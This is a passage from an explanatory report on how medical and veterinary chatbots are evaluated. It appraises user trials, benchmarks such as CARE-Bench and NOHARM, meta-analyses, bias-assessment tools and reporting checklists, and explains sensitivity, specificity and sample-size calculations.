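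Simulated patients probably do too well because they start from a complete, well-organised description. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which tests whether models give in to patients' mistaken beliefs, acknowledges a similar problem. Its simulated patients come from medical cases with known diagnoses, and one believes it has "Chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula", a phrase few patients would use. Simulated users remain a cheap way to find faults that probably need fixing before a trial, but a chatbot that passes with them still needs testing with people.

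### How far the Oxford result reaches

None of the participants was ill. They read in the scenario that their neck was stiff, which a sick person would have to notice, so the task was easier than real life in that respect. It was harder in another, because participants couldn't answer the chatbot's questions if the scenario didn't include the answers. People in pain may also be more careful than people paid £2.25 for a survey, or too frightened to read a long reply. These differences could make the percentages too high or too low, but they affected all four groups, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the percentages.

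The ten scenarios covered common conditions that many people recognise, and searching the web may work less well for rare ones. The control group would also be harder to reproduce today, because people told to search the web would often read AI-written summaries, which were still limited in search results in late 2024. Repeating the study would therefore partly compare one AI product with another.

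The trial's most obvious limitation is the age of its models. GPT-4o is several generations behind OpenAI's current models, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's authors argues that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But the best-known of those studies, such as the test of ChatGPT Health, did not include users. They show that newer models still misjudge urgency, but not whether people still miss the right answer when a chatbot gives it.

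### Has the gap narrowed?

There seems to be no published repeat of the Oxford trial with a 2026 model, so nobody can say how much people's decisions have improved with newer chatbots, though there is evidence about parts of the problem.

The models' own triage advice has probably improved. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes and found that newer models were no better overall. The best scored 78%. Later models have done better on other tests, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on the clear cases in AcuityBench. The tests differ too much to compare these scores directly with the models' scores in the Oxford study, but users now have more to gain from following a chatbot's advice.

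Chatbots can also get more information from people by interviewing them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more detail, using either standard medical-history questions or questions they chose themselves over a minimum number of turns. These four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version at including the right diagnosis among five suggestions. Accuracy was 77.5% for the versions with standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

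Unlike the Oxford participants, these people had real symptoms. The team scored the chatbot against diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them, but only 1,228 participants (9%) reported one. The accuracy figures therefore leave out people who recovered without seeing a clinician, and some of the reported diagnoses may be wrong.

The study also scored only the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. Participants in the Oxford study struggled to choose among about two suggestions, and choosing among five may be harder. Interviewing users could therefore reduce the accuracy lost between the scenario and the chatbot's reply without reducing the larger loss between the reply and the user's decision.

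In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the Oxford trial, Ranji argues that human clinicians are still better at real triage because they are trained to work out a diagnosis from incomplete, disorganised information. Breda's study offers some evidence against this, since the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But those clinicians couldn't question the patient, which is the skill Ranji has in mind.

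### Clinicians as users

Doctors and nurses use language models too, and their training should help them recognise a bad suggestion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined studies that compared clinicians working with a model to clinicians working alone. They found ten eligible studies published by June 2025, but the studies measured such different things that each main estimate comes from only two or three of them.

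| Outcome | Studies combined | Clinicians with a model, compared with clinicians alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis and treatment decisions | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 minutes shorter to 4.97 longer |

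The interval for accuracy is so wide that it rules out almost nothing, probably because two studies provide very little information about how much results vary between studies. A common method allows for this by multiplying the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96.

The combined score is the only statistically significant improvement in the table, but its prediction interval runs from 31.65 points worse to 41.42 points better. A prediction interval gives the range of effects to expect in a new setting, whereas a confidence interval gives a range for the average effect across studies. Doctors at a hospital that adopted such a model could therefore do much better or much worse.

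The review also found that models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26 to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model didn't always do better than it did. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result, in which doctors with a model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. Even with medical training, it is still difficult to decide when to accept a model's suggestion.

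Many of these trials are also too small to detect a modest benefit. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial whose researchers calculated that they needed 35 doctors per group. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference in diagnostic scores, and a pilot study suggested that scores have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 24 points. The usual formula gives the same number:

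doctors per group = 2 × 7.84 × spread² / difference² = 2 × 7.84 × 24² / 16² ≈ 35

To detect a five-point difference, about the size of the improvement in Wang's review, the trial would need about 360 doctors per group.

### Designing a user study

A useful study lets participants ask questions in their own words. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an online experiment on how chatbots should communicate risk, had participants click "Send" on questions that the researchers had written and read replies prepared in advance. This kept the conversations identical, which suits a comparison of warning messages, but it couldn't show what happens when a user leaves out a symptom. The experiment measured trust and confidence, so it also couldn't show whether participants decided correctly.

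The main outcome should be the action each person chooses, scored against a reference standard set in advance, with under-triage and over-triage counted separately. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that the evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice about symptoms comes largely from what they say they intend to do. Even the Oxford trial recorded a choice on a screen. Observing what people actually do requires patients with real symptoms.

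Researchers should also save every conversation and score the model alone on the same cases. The Oxford team used these two measurements to find the stage at which correct answers were lost. If a chatbot does badly alone, it needs better medical knowledge or judgement. If it does badly only in conversation, it needs to ask better questions. If users ignore its correct advice, it needs to write clearer replies.

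The control group should use whatever the chatbot would replace, and researchers should record what its members actually used, including AI summaries. Every group in Li's trial had the chatbot, because there were too few doctors to provide ordinary care for comparison and many of them didn't want researchers to record the care they gave. The trial can therefore show that the tutorials helped people use the chatbot, but not that the chatbot was better than the alternatives.

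Another option is to ask everyone for an answer before and after they get help. A trial in China with a target of 6,360 participants did this using 48 vignettes, and randomly assigned people to a DeepSeek model or a search engine, according to the registry record published by Syfrah (2025). The trial finished in July 2025, and the record gives no results. Asking twice shows how much the tool changed each person's mind, but people may stick to a first guess they wouldn't otherwise have made.

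The same trial has a more serious weakness. Its rules exclude chatbot users who finish in under six minutes, search-engine users who finish in under three, and anyone who answers "don't know". Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but removing different kinds of people from each group afterwards can undo that. The six-minute minimum also excludes people who read one chatbot reply and act on it within two minutes, whose decisions are important to measure.

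Researchers should therefore count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who barely use the chatbot, who can be the majority. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 17% of the patients offered a chatbot at a Chinese hospital used it before their appointment. Some losses are unavoidable. The Oxford team replaced 98 participants whose chatbot had failed to respond, and another 101 quit partway through, between 20 and 30 from each group. Losses are less worrying when they are spread this evenly, but researchers need to publish the numbers so that readers can judge them.

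The number of answers a trial needs depends on the smallest difference that matters. If about 43% of people choose the right action without the chatbot, a trial needs roughly 1,550 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of five percentage points. The Oxford trial's 600 answers per group gave it the same chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points. The answers should also come from many more than ten scenarios, including plenty in which nothing serious is wrong.

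### People whom online panels miss

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice to patients, cites a national survey in which 36% of US adults had basic or below-basic health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. Online panels are a poor way to reach such people, because their members choose to read and answer surveys. The Oxford trial matched its sample to UK demographics, but everyone in it spoke English and had signed up to a survey site. The DeepSeek trial accepted only people with a record of good survey answers.

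Li and colleagues tested their chatbot in people's own communities, and 59% of their participants lived in rural areas. Two pilot studies found problems that a test on an office computer would have missed. In one, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, among them older people and those who had difficulty reading, so the team added speech recognition. In the other, only 4 of 10 people in mountainous regions finished a consultation before the team adapted the chatbot to weak internet connections.

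The tutorials raised scores more among people aged 40 or over (0.76 points) than among younger people (0.38), and more in towns (0.73) than in the countryside (0.53).

Because of such differences, an average improvement can hide harm to some users. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of right decisions by 15 percentage points among the 64% of people with better health literacy and lowers it by 10 points among the other 36%. The overall share rises by 6 points, so a study that reported only this average would make the chatbot look beneficial even though it makes more than a third of its users worse off.

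To detect this, researchers need to measure health literacy at the start, randomise within each level, and recruit enough people to analyse each level separately. Someone should read the scenarios aloud to participants who find reading hard, or the study will partly measure how well they understood the scenario. Participants whose first language isn't English should be free to use the language they would choose at home, and clinicians fluent in that language should check the scenarios. The control group should have the same choice, because people without a chatbot might ask a relative who speaks their language.

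## What published studies of medical advice have found

Most published tests of medical chatbots do not involve patients or members of the public. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* sorted 142 evaluations by method. Medical professionals rated the model's answers in 80 of them, the model answered exam-style questions in 53, and the other nine combined the two methods. GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT used when it launched in 2022, accounted for just over half of the models tested.

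Some studies give the model written cases and count correct diagnoses, but they usually leave out cases where the person has nothing wrong. Researchers like this design because it is quick and cheap, but it doesn't show what happens to someone who acts on a chatbot's advice.

### The reviews of 2025

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The best-known one on this subject, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), covers 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024, most of which tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. On average, the models gave the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time, and the team compared this with physicians' accuracy.

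| Physicians | Lead over the models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

"Non-experts" here are trainees, and "experts" are doctors beyond that stage, who aren't necessarily specialists in the disease. The interval in the middle row is consistent with trainees being anywhere from 15 points better than chatbots to 14 points worse, so it doesn't establish that chatbots had drawn level with junior doctors by 2024. Only 17 of the 83 studies tested physicians, so some of each gap may come from differences in the cases.

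The team rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) at high risk of bias, mainly because they used few cases or because nobody could tell whether the model had seen the cases in training. The smallest study had six cases and the largest had 751. The team also found signs of publication bias, which occurs when studies with less interesting results go unpublished.

Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies that compared models with clinicians on 4,762 cases. Across the studies, the models' first diagnosis was right in 25% to 97.8% of cases and their triage advice in 66.5% to 98%. The reviewers rated 20 of the 30 studies at high risk of bias, and no study used a model on patients as they came in.

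Even those ranges overstate the models' accuracy, because when a study tested several models, Shan's team recorded only the best result. If ten equally good models each had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent mistakes on 50 cases, the top score would average about 71% by chance alone.

The newest models in both reviews date from 2024, so the reviews' figures shouldn't be quoted as evidence that current chatbots are accurate or inaccurate.

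### Why an average of percentages means little

An earlier version of Takita's review, *Diagnostic Performance Comparison between Generative AI and Physicians* (2024), included 54 studies. It put the models' average accuracy at 56.9%, and physicians did significantly better, by 14.4 points. In the later version, which included 83 studies, the models' average accuracy was almost five points lower and the physicians' lead was no longer significant. Models weren't getting worse over those months, so the drop came from either a different mix of studies or chance, which is possible because the two confidence intervals overlap.

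"Percentage correct" measures different things in different studies. Some of the studies Takita reviewed asked for a diagnosis in free text, while others let the model pick from options, where guessing alone would get some answers right. The cases ranged from emergency records to published puzzles.

For this reason, *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a review of 33 studies with numerical results, did not pool those results. Four of its studies on high blood pressure show the effect pooling would have had.

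| What ChatGPT had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer common questions about high blood pressure | 17 of 20 answers appropriate |
| Answer a larger set of such questions | 93 of 100 appropriate |
| Answer questions drawn from Japanese guidelines | 20 of 31 correct |
| Recommend drugs for real patients at a rural clinic | 2 of 40 recommendations agreed with the cardiologist's |

Adding these up gives 132 out of 191, or 69%, which doesn't measure performance on any one task or group of patients. The last study treated one cardiologist's choices as correct and gave ChatGPT limited information, so disagreement doesn't prove that ChatGPT was wrong. But it is the only one of the four in which the model had to decide something about a particular person, and it had by far the worst result.

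Another study in the cardiology review tested ChatGPT on emergencies that a bystander might face. The chatbot named the right diagnosis in 94% of replies, but it advised calling emergency services in only 54% of cases and gave correct first aid guidance in 45%. A single average accuracy score would have hidden how often it failed to advise calling for help, which was the most serious failure.

*Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 studies and found an average score of 72%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 75%. Individual results ranged from 43% to 90%, and almost all of that variation (99%, by the usual statistic) reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The narrow interval measures only the precision of the average, so it doesn't predict how well a chatbot will do on the next exam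 or with the next patient.

Pooling results makes sense when studies cover the same condition in similar people, use the same threshold, and report both sensitivity and specificity. Very few chatbot studies from this period could be pooled under these criteria.

### Advice that could do harm

Medical advice often consists of several steps, and leaving one out can be far worse than adding an unnecessary one. Sensitivity and specificity give every miss the same weight and cover one condition at a time. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the potential for harm directly in *First, do NOHARM*.

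One study used 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists, rewritten so that nobody could identify the patients. The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a particular scan or starting a particular drug, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Good advice should include any action rated 7 or more and leave out any rated 3 or less. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counted as potentially severe harm only if all three physicians agreed on that rating.

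The latest version of the paper reports 2026 tests of 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following a system's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools made the fewest errors. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

In 37% of cases, there was at least one single action whose omission would have been severe. Among those cases, the worst system may have left out such an action in as many as two-thirds, and the best in at most 8%.

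These harms could follow if someone treated the advice as complete, which a doctor might not do. The automatic grader was also strict, and often marked a step as missing when the reply implied it without stating it. But the study could have undercounted missing steps too, because the team got its list of actions from eight language models, and the list may lack important steps that none of them proposed.

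Wu's team checked for contamination with a method others could copy. They published some cases, kept the rest private, and then deliberately made two models memorise the public ones. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so a similar gap in another model's scores would be a clear sign of memorisation. None of the models under test showed such a gap.

The team also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They did better when they could use AI. But many barely used it, and those who used it more often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. Adding everything it proposed would have made their plans better than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's. In the Oxford trial, members of the public also left out correct answers that chatbots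 had given them.

These findings all concern advice to doctors about puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems. They can't show how safe the same systems are for a patient asking alone, who may not know which steps are missing from the advice.

Some researchers want to do without physicians' ratings altogether. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a panel of language models to score answers for several kinds of harm, and reports 99,715 scores for 2,849 answers. Scoring the same answer 35 times doesn't add cases. The paper also cites a study in which models acting as judges hardly agreed at all on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). Wu's grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78), probably because it had the easier job of matching each recommendation to a list that physicians had already rated.

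### Whether to ask or to advise

A person who types "I feel dizzy" hasn't given enough information to support any advice on urgency. The sensible reply is to ask a question, but most tests can't score that. *CARE-Bench* counts asking as one of four actions, along with self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. Its 500 cases are rebuilt from real medical conversations and split into up to three stages as the patient reveals more, and the right action can change at each stage.

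The researchers tested 11 models on 123 of these cases, with 269 stages in all. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Even with the instruction, the models got every stage of a case right only about a third of the time. The usual mistake was to recommend a doctor's appointment too early, which could end the conversation before the patient mentioned the symptom that mattered.

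The paper also gives error rates for urgent care, from which readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity. These are the results for five of the models with the short instruction.

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care | Told to see a professional when asking or self-care was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 48.0% |
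| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 0.5% | 44.7% |

The test included 51 urgent stages and 218 others. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the urgent stages, missed 5 and raised 36 false alarms, giving it a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 83.5%. When it advised urgent care, it was right 56% of the time. If only 2% of the people asking needed urgent care, the same error rates would make that advice right about 10% of the time. Because the test had only 51 urgent stages, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 21%.

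The cases are tidier than real conversations. GPT-5.5 drafted them, a doctoral student in public health screened the cases it flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. GPT-5.5 also classified every reply, including its own. Two human reviewers checked 120 of these classifications and agreed with 95% and 85% of them. At each stage, the models received everything the patient had disclosed so far as one message instead of holding a conversation, so asking a good question couldn't get them a better answer from the patient. A length limit may also have cut off the advice in about 9% of replies.

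### Triage on hospital records

In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) proposed SAFE-Triage, a framework for testing emergency triage tools that talk to patients. It combines human ratings, automatic text measures, ratings by a language model and simulated cases of dangerous illness. They used it to compare GPT-5.2 with instructions to a hybrid tool that asked yes-or-no questions and used a statistical model to set the urgency.

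The team used 10,030 records from an American hospital database to compare each tool's urgency level with the one a triage nurse had recorded, on a five-level scale where 1 is the most urgent.

| | GPT-5.2 with instructions | Hybrid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the nurse | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the nurse | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Less urgent, among level 1 patients only | 67.1% | 85.1% |

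GPT-5.2 under-triaged 13% of patients overall but two-thirds of the sickest patients. It put nearly all of those at only one level less urgent than it should have, which still means very urgent care. The hybrid tool put 45% of the sickest patients at level 3 or a less urgent level.

The framework measures several things that a two-by-two table can't, including whether a tool asks enough questions, how readable its replies are and how much they vary. When the team ran 40 written cases 20 times each, the hybrid tool always gave a case the same urgency level, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common level for a case in 85% of runs. The hybrid tool was also less accurate, so a consistent tool isn't necessarily a reliable one. Two critical care doctors and two lay raters judged how well the tools communicated on the same 40 cases, and the two groups' ratings had almost no correlation. The lay raters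 were healthy postgraduate students, and patients might well disagree with both groups.

The study has a serious gap. It can't show whether either tool can safely tell somebody to stay at home, because every patient in the records was admitted to hospital and only 43 of the 10,030 were at the two least urgent levels. The nurses could see the patients and their vital signs but the tools couldn't, so some disagreements may not be errors by the tools. The doctors who rated the written cases knew which tool was which. The hybrid tool's score is probably too high, because the team tested it on the same records they had used to fit the statistical model.

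### Questions that doctors ask

OpenAI has built two benchmarks that score whole replies against criteria written by doctors. It made HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *HealthBench Professional* followed in 2026 and covers clinicians' use of ChatGPT at work for advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote its conversations, and at least three of them worked on each set of criteria.

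Criteria like these can give a reply credit for explaining a risk clearly or admitting uncertainty, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure. But they can't produce an error rate. A reply can meet most of the criteria and fail the most important one, and averaging over thousands of replies makes such failures hard to see.

OpenAI also chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its own best models. That keeps the benchmark useful as models improve, but it means a score doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT is right in a doctor's ordinary work. The selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors, whose weak points it didn't target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 in its product for clinicians beat a physician baseline, with the largest gains in documentation and research, neither of which is advice to a patient.

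### How reviewers judge bias

Nouri's team assessed its 36 exam studies with a modified version of QUADAS-2, the predecessor of QUADAS-3, and rated most of them at low risk of bias in every domain. Those ratings are reasonable for judging how well the studies measured exam performance, because exam answers can be scored against a settled key.

The team had to replace the rating tool's domain on choosing patients with one on choosing questions, so a study can earn a perfect rating without including any patients. The rating therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 scored about 81% on exams, but not the review's suggestion that its findings bear on clinical decisions. The "63 different LLMs" that the review says the team tested are 63 results from five families of models, 53 of them from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

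The cardiology reviewers adapted the same tool differently, rating a study at high risk if its cases were simplified or undescribed and so didn't reflect the variety of real practice. An exam study could be rated low risk under Nouri's version and high risk under theirs, so a "low risk" label is useful only to readers who know which questions the reviewers asked.

Reviewers were changing or skipping these checks before chatbots arrived. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) covered 48 reviews of diagnostic AI, mostly software that reads medical images. Twelve didn't assess quality at all, and only 27 used QUADAS-2. Reviewers who used it most often had doubts about how studies had chosen patients, and rated 57.5% of studies at high or unclear risk of bias for this reason.

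*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-domain tool for studies in which people judge a model's answers.

| Domain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Questions | Researchers write questions that patients wouldn't ask, or correct their spelling and split them up |
| Reference answers | The model answer is better or worse than a real doctor's |
| Model's answers | Researchers generate several and score only the best |
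| Evaluators | Doctors rate empathy, patients rate accuracy, or raters know which answers came from AI |
| Outcomes | Researchers choose the measures after seeing the results |

Tidying up a patient's message removes part of what makes the task hard, though the change may seem harmless. Raters may recognise a chatbot's style even when the answers are unlabelled, so the tool includes advice to ask them whether they could tell which answers came from a chatbot.

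QUADAS-2 covers how researchers chose their patients, and a careful reviewer can apply the same question to vignettes, so it seems unfair of Ye's team to argue that older tools don't cover the choice of questions at all. The Alberta tool's real advantage is that reviewers don't have to adapt it first. In a pilot, pairs of physicians gave the same rating 86% of the time across 16 studies. They agreed least, 69% of the time, on how researchers had selected the model's answers. The tool doesn't apply to studies scored entirely by software. It leaves the overall verdict to the reader, though its developers think one high-risk domain is usually enough for a negative verdict.

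### How few studies use real patients' data

A systematic review in *JAMA* by Bedi and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in healthcare used data from real patient care. The share varies by field and by review. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of 187 studies of eye care, 24.1% used real patients' data, and another 25.7% gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell. In the review by Shan's team, 13 of the 30 studies drew on records of patients' visits, according to its list of case sources, but it included only studies that also tested clinicians, which tend to be more careful.

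Studies that use real medical records don't necessarily test how patients use chatbots. Clinicians write those records, so even a study of 10,000 of them may include no questions typed by patients.

Only five of the 187 ophthalmology studies (2.7%) looked at calibration or uncertainty, such as whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. People deciding whether to act on a chatbot's advice have little besides its stated confidence to help them judge it.

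### What the reporting checklists require

Reviewers can't assess details that a study leaves out. Only 18 of the 30 studies in Shan's review gave the model version or the test date. Three recent checklists, CHART, STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM, list what authors should report.

| Checklist | Kind of study | Examples of what authors must report |
|---|---|---|
| CHART | Chatbots that give health advice | Model and version, exact prompts, dates and method of access, how researchers defined a good answer, who scored the answers and whether they knew the source |
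| STARD-AI | AI tests scored against a reference standard | Intended use, where the data came from, how the cut-off was set, a table of results against the reference standard, unclear results |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Language models used for prediction and other healthcare tasks | Model and training-data dates, instructions and settings, how people assessed the output, what human oversight the use involves |

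A study of whether a chatbot recognises emergencies in written cases could reasonably follow both CHART and STARD-AI. CHART would require the researchers to publish the prompts and the scoring rule, and STARD-AI would require the counts from which readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity.

Following a reporting checklist does not ensure that a study's methods are sound. As Ye and colleagues point out, authors can fully report a study whose evaluators knew which answers came from the chatbot. They could also satisfy a checklist by accurately stating that one author set all the correct answers, although that is a bad way to set them.

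### A worked appraisal

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on triage for fever in Nigerian primary care. The researchers generated 200 vignettes by computer, using statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres in Oyo State. Each vignette gives the patient's age, temperature, other vital signs, symptoms and malaria test result. The models had to choose between "refer now", "refer today" and "treat here". The paper's main findings are that all six models had a safety score of 100% and that the most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the right answer 67.5% of the time.

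A QUADAS-3 assessment starts by describing an ideal trial. For this study, that trial would enrol every patient who came to these centres with a fever. Health workers would enter their findings into the system they actually use, and a panel that hadn't seen the system's advice would use hospital tests and follow-up to decide who had needed referral. The study differs from that trial in every QUADAS-3 domain.

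| Domain | What the researchers did | Risk of bias | Concern about applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Generated vignettes in eight disease categories, half of them emergencies | High | High |
| Index test | Gave named models one fixed prompt and extracted the answers with software | Low for four models, high for two | High |
| Target condition | One author assigned every correct answer from published guidelines | High | Moderate |
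| Analysis | Counted unreadable replies as safe and gave no table of answers by category | High | Not assessed |

The vignettes cover malaria, typhoid, pneumonia, meningitis and sepsis, but no colds or other mild infections. Uncomplicated malaria is the only condition among them that a health worker should treat on the spot. Few cases would therefore show whether a model is too quick to refer people with minor illnesses. Half of the cases are emergencies, which the paper attributes to the centres' case mix, but that share would be surprisingly high for primary care. The text gives 40 "treat here" cases, while the table lists 47 cases of uncomplicated malaria under that label.

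The study handled the index test mostly well. All six models got the same prompt, and software picked out the answers, so nobody's expectations could affect the scoring. But two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B, almost never gave an answer the software could read. A limit of 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, may have cut them off before they gave one. Their results show only that the format didn't suit them.

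The results may not apply to the health centres, which use a platform called Iyawo that runs on Claude Sonnet, because the researchers tested the model without the platform. They conclude that "clinically engineered systems" with built-in guidelines beat general-purpose models by up to 28.5 points, but their experiment didn't include such a system. Claude Sonnet got the same prompt as the other models, so the gap is between two general-purpose models.

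The paper declares that the author who set the correct answers also founded Iyawo and is its only developer. The model that Iyawo uses came top. Nothing suggests that he favoured it, but having an independent panel set the answers would have removed the doubt and shown how often doctors disagree about these cases.

The safety score is the weakest part. It is the share of the 100 "refer now" cases in which the model didn't answer "treat here". A meningitis case counts as safe even if the model would refer the patient later that day, without urgency. So does any case in which the software could find no answer, which is how two models scored 100% for safety and 1% or less for accuracy.

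A model that answered "refer now" to all 200 vignettes would have a safety score of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were less accurate than this, at 43% and 39%.

The published figures aren't enough to calculate the sensitivity either. Claude Sonnet was right about 135 vignettes, and at most 100 of those were the less urgent ones, so it recognised at least 35 of the 100 emergencies. Its sensitivity for immediate referral is therefore between 35% and 100%.

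The one finding that holds up is that none of the four models with readable answers recommended treating any of the 100 severe cases at the health centre. By the paper's confidence interval, the true rate of that error on similar vignettes could be as high as 3.6%, and probably somewhat higher, because vignettes generated from the same few disease patterns aren't fully independent. The researchers could make the study much more informative without further testing by publishing how often each model gave each of the three answers in each category.

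## Testing veterinary advice

The two-by-two table works as well for a dog as for a person, but it is harder to fill in because the dog can't say what is wrong and the owner decides which tests to pay for. Vets also sometimes euthanize a sick animal before anyone has found the cause.

### What an owner can report

Vets separate symptoms, which a patient feels, from signs, which someone else can observe. A chatbot asked about a pet gets only signs, and often the owner has already interpreted them. For example, "My dog had a fit" is partly a diagnosis, and it can be wrong. In *A prospective observational longitudinal study of new-onset seizures and newly diagnosed epilepsy*, vets found that 13 dogs with apparent seizures didn't have epilepsy. Five had fainted because of a heart or circulation problem, two had a head tremor that Bulldogs are prone to, and one had immune-mediated haemolytic anaemia,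 the disease in Sassy's story.

The *International veterinary epilepsy task force consensus proposal* recommends that owners fill in a standard questionnaire and film the episode if they can. Owners who ask a chatbot have usually done neither, so a test that gives the chatbot a vet's tidy summary doesn't show how well it handles an owner's incomplete account.

Owners also leave out things they don't regard as signs of a health problem. *To see or not to see the vet* (Farrow, O'Neill and Packer, 2026) describes owners of flat-faced dogs who think breathing trouble is normal for the breed, and others who attribute signs of pain to old age. Such owners are unlikely to mention these problems unless the chatbot asks.

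What is normal depends on the animal. A heart rate of 180 beats a minute is ordinary for a cat at the clinic but alarming in a resting Labrador. Disease rates also vary. A twisted stomach mostly affects large, deep-chested dogs, so a chatbot's warning about one is much more likely to be right for a Great Dane than for a terrier.

Testers should therefore report results by species, and by breed or body type where that matters. Most of the evidence so far is about dogs. *AI applications in veterinary digital health* (Polapragada, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of veterinary AI, and 13 of them were about dogs.

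### Diagnoses that nobody confirms

Vets often treat the most likely cause and see whether the animal improves, because many owners can't afford more tests. The unconfirmed diagnosis then goes into the record.

Vets can't always classify a dog's epilepsy, even in hospitals with scanners. Of the 358 dogs with epilepsy in *Retrospective epidemiological study of canine epilepsy in Japan*, only 185 had an MRI scan and 35 had a spinal fluid test. Vets recorded 172 cases of idiopathic epilepsy, which has no identifiable cause, and 76 of structural epilepsy, which comes from a visible brain abnormality. They couldn't classify the other 110.

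If a tester dropped those 110 unscanned cases, structural epilepsy would account for 31% of the rest. The true share could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the 110 had it, to 52%, if all of them did. It is probably above 31%, since 80 of the 110 had their first seizure outside the usual age range for idiopathic epilepsy and 60 had neurological deficits. The standard correction for unverified cases would not fix this, because the owner's budget and the animal's condition both affect which animals get a scan.

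Euthanasia ends the follow-up that might have settled a diagnosis. In the seizure study, five dogs probably had structural epilepsy, but their owners declined a scan, a spinal fluid test and a post-mortem examination. Vets had put down three of them by the end of the study. Death is also weaker evidence of serious illness in animals than in people, because an owner may choose euthanasia for a treatable condition when surgery costs too much.

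A pathologist can examine a euthanised animal soon after the vet's last notes, which can give a better reference standard than most human patients get. Kaczmarska, Christen and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings 35th Symposium ESVN‐ECVN*, describe a four-month-old Bengal kitten with seizures that drugs couldn't control. Blood tests, a brain scan and spinal fluid were all normal. After the owners chose euthanasia, the post-mortem showed brain damage, and genome sequencing pointed to a mutation in a gene that causes a treatable epilepsy in people. If a chatbot test had based its answer key only on results from the kitten's lifetime, the key would have been wrong.

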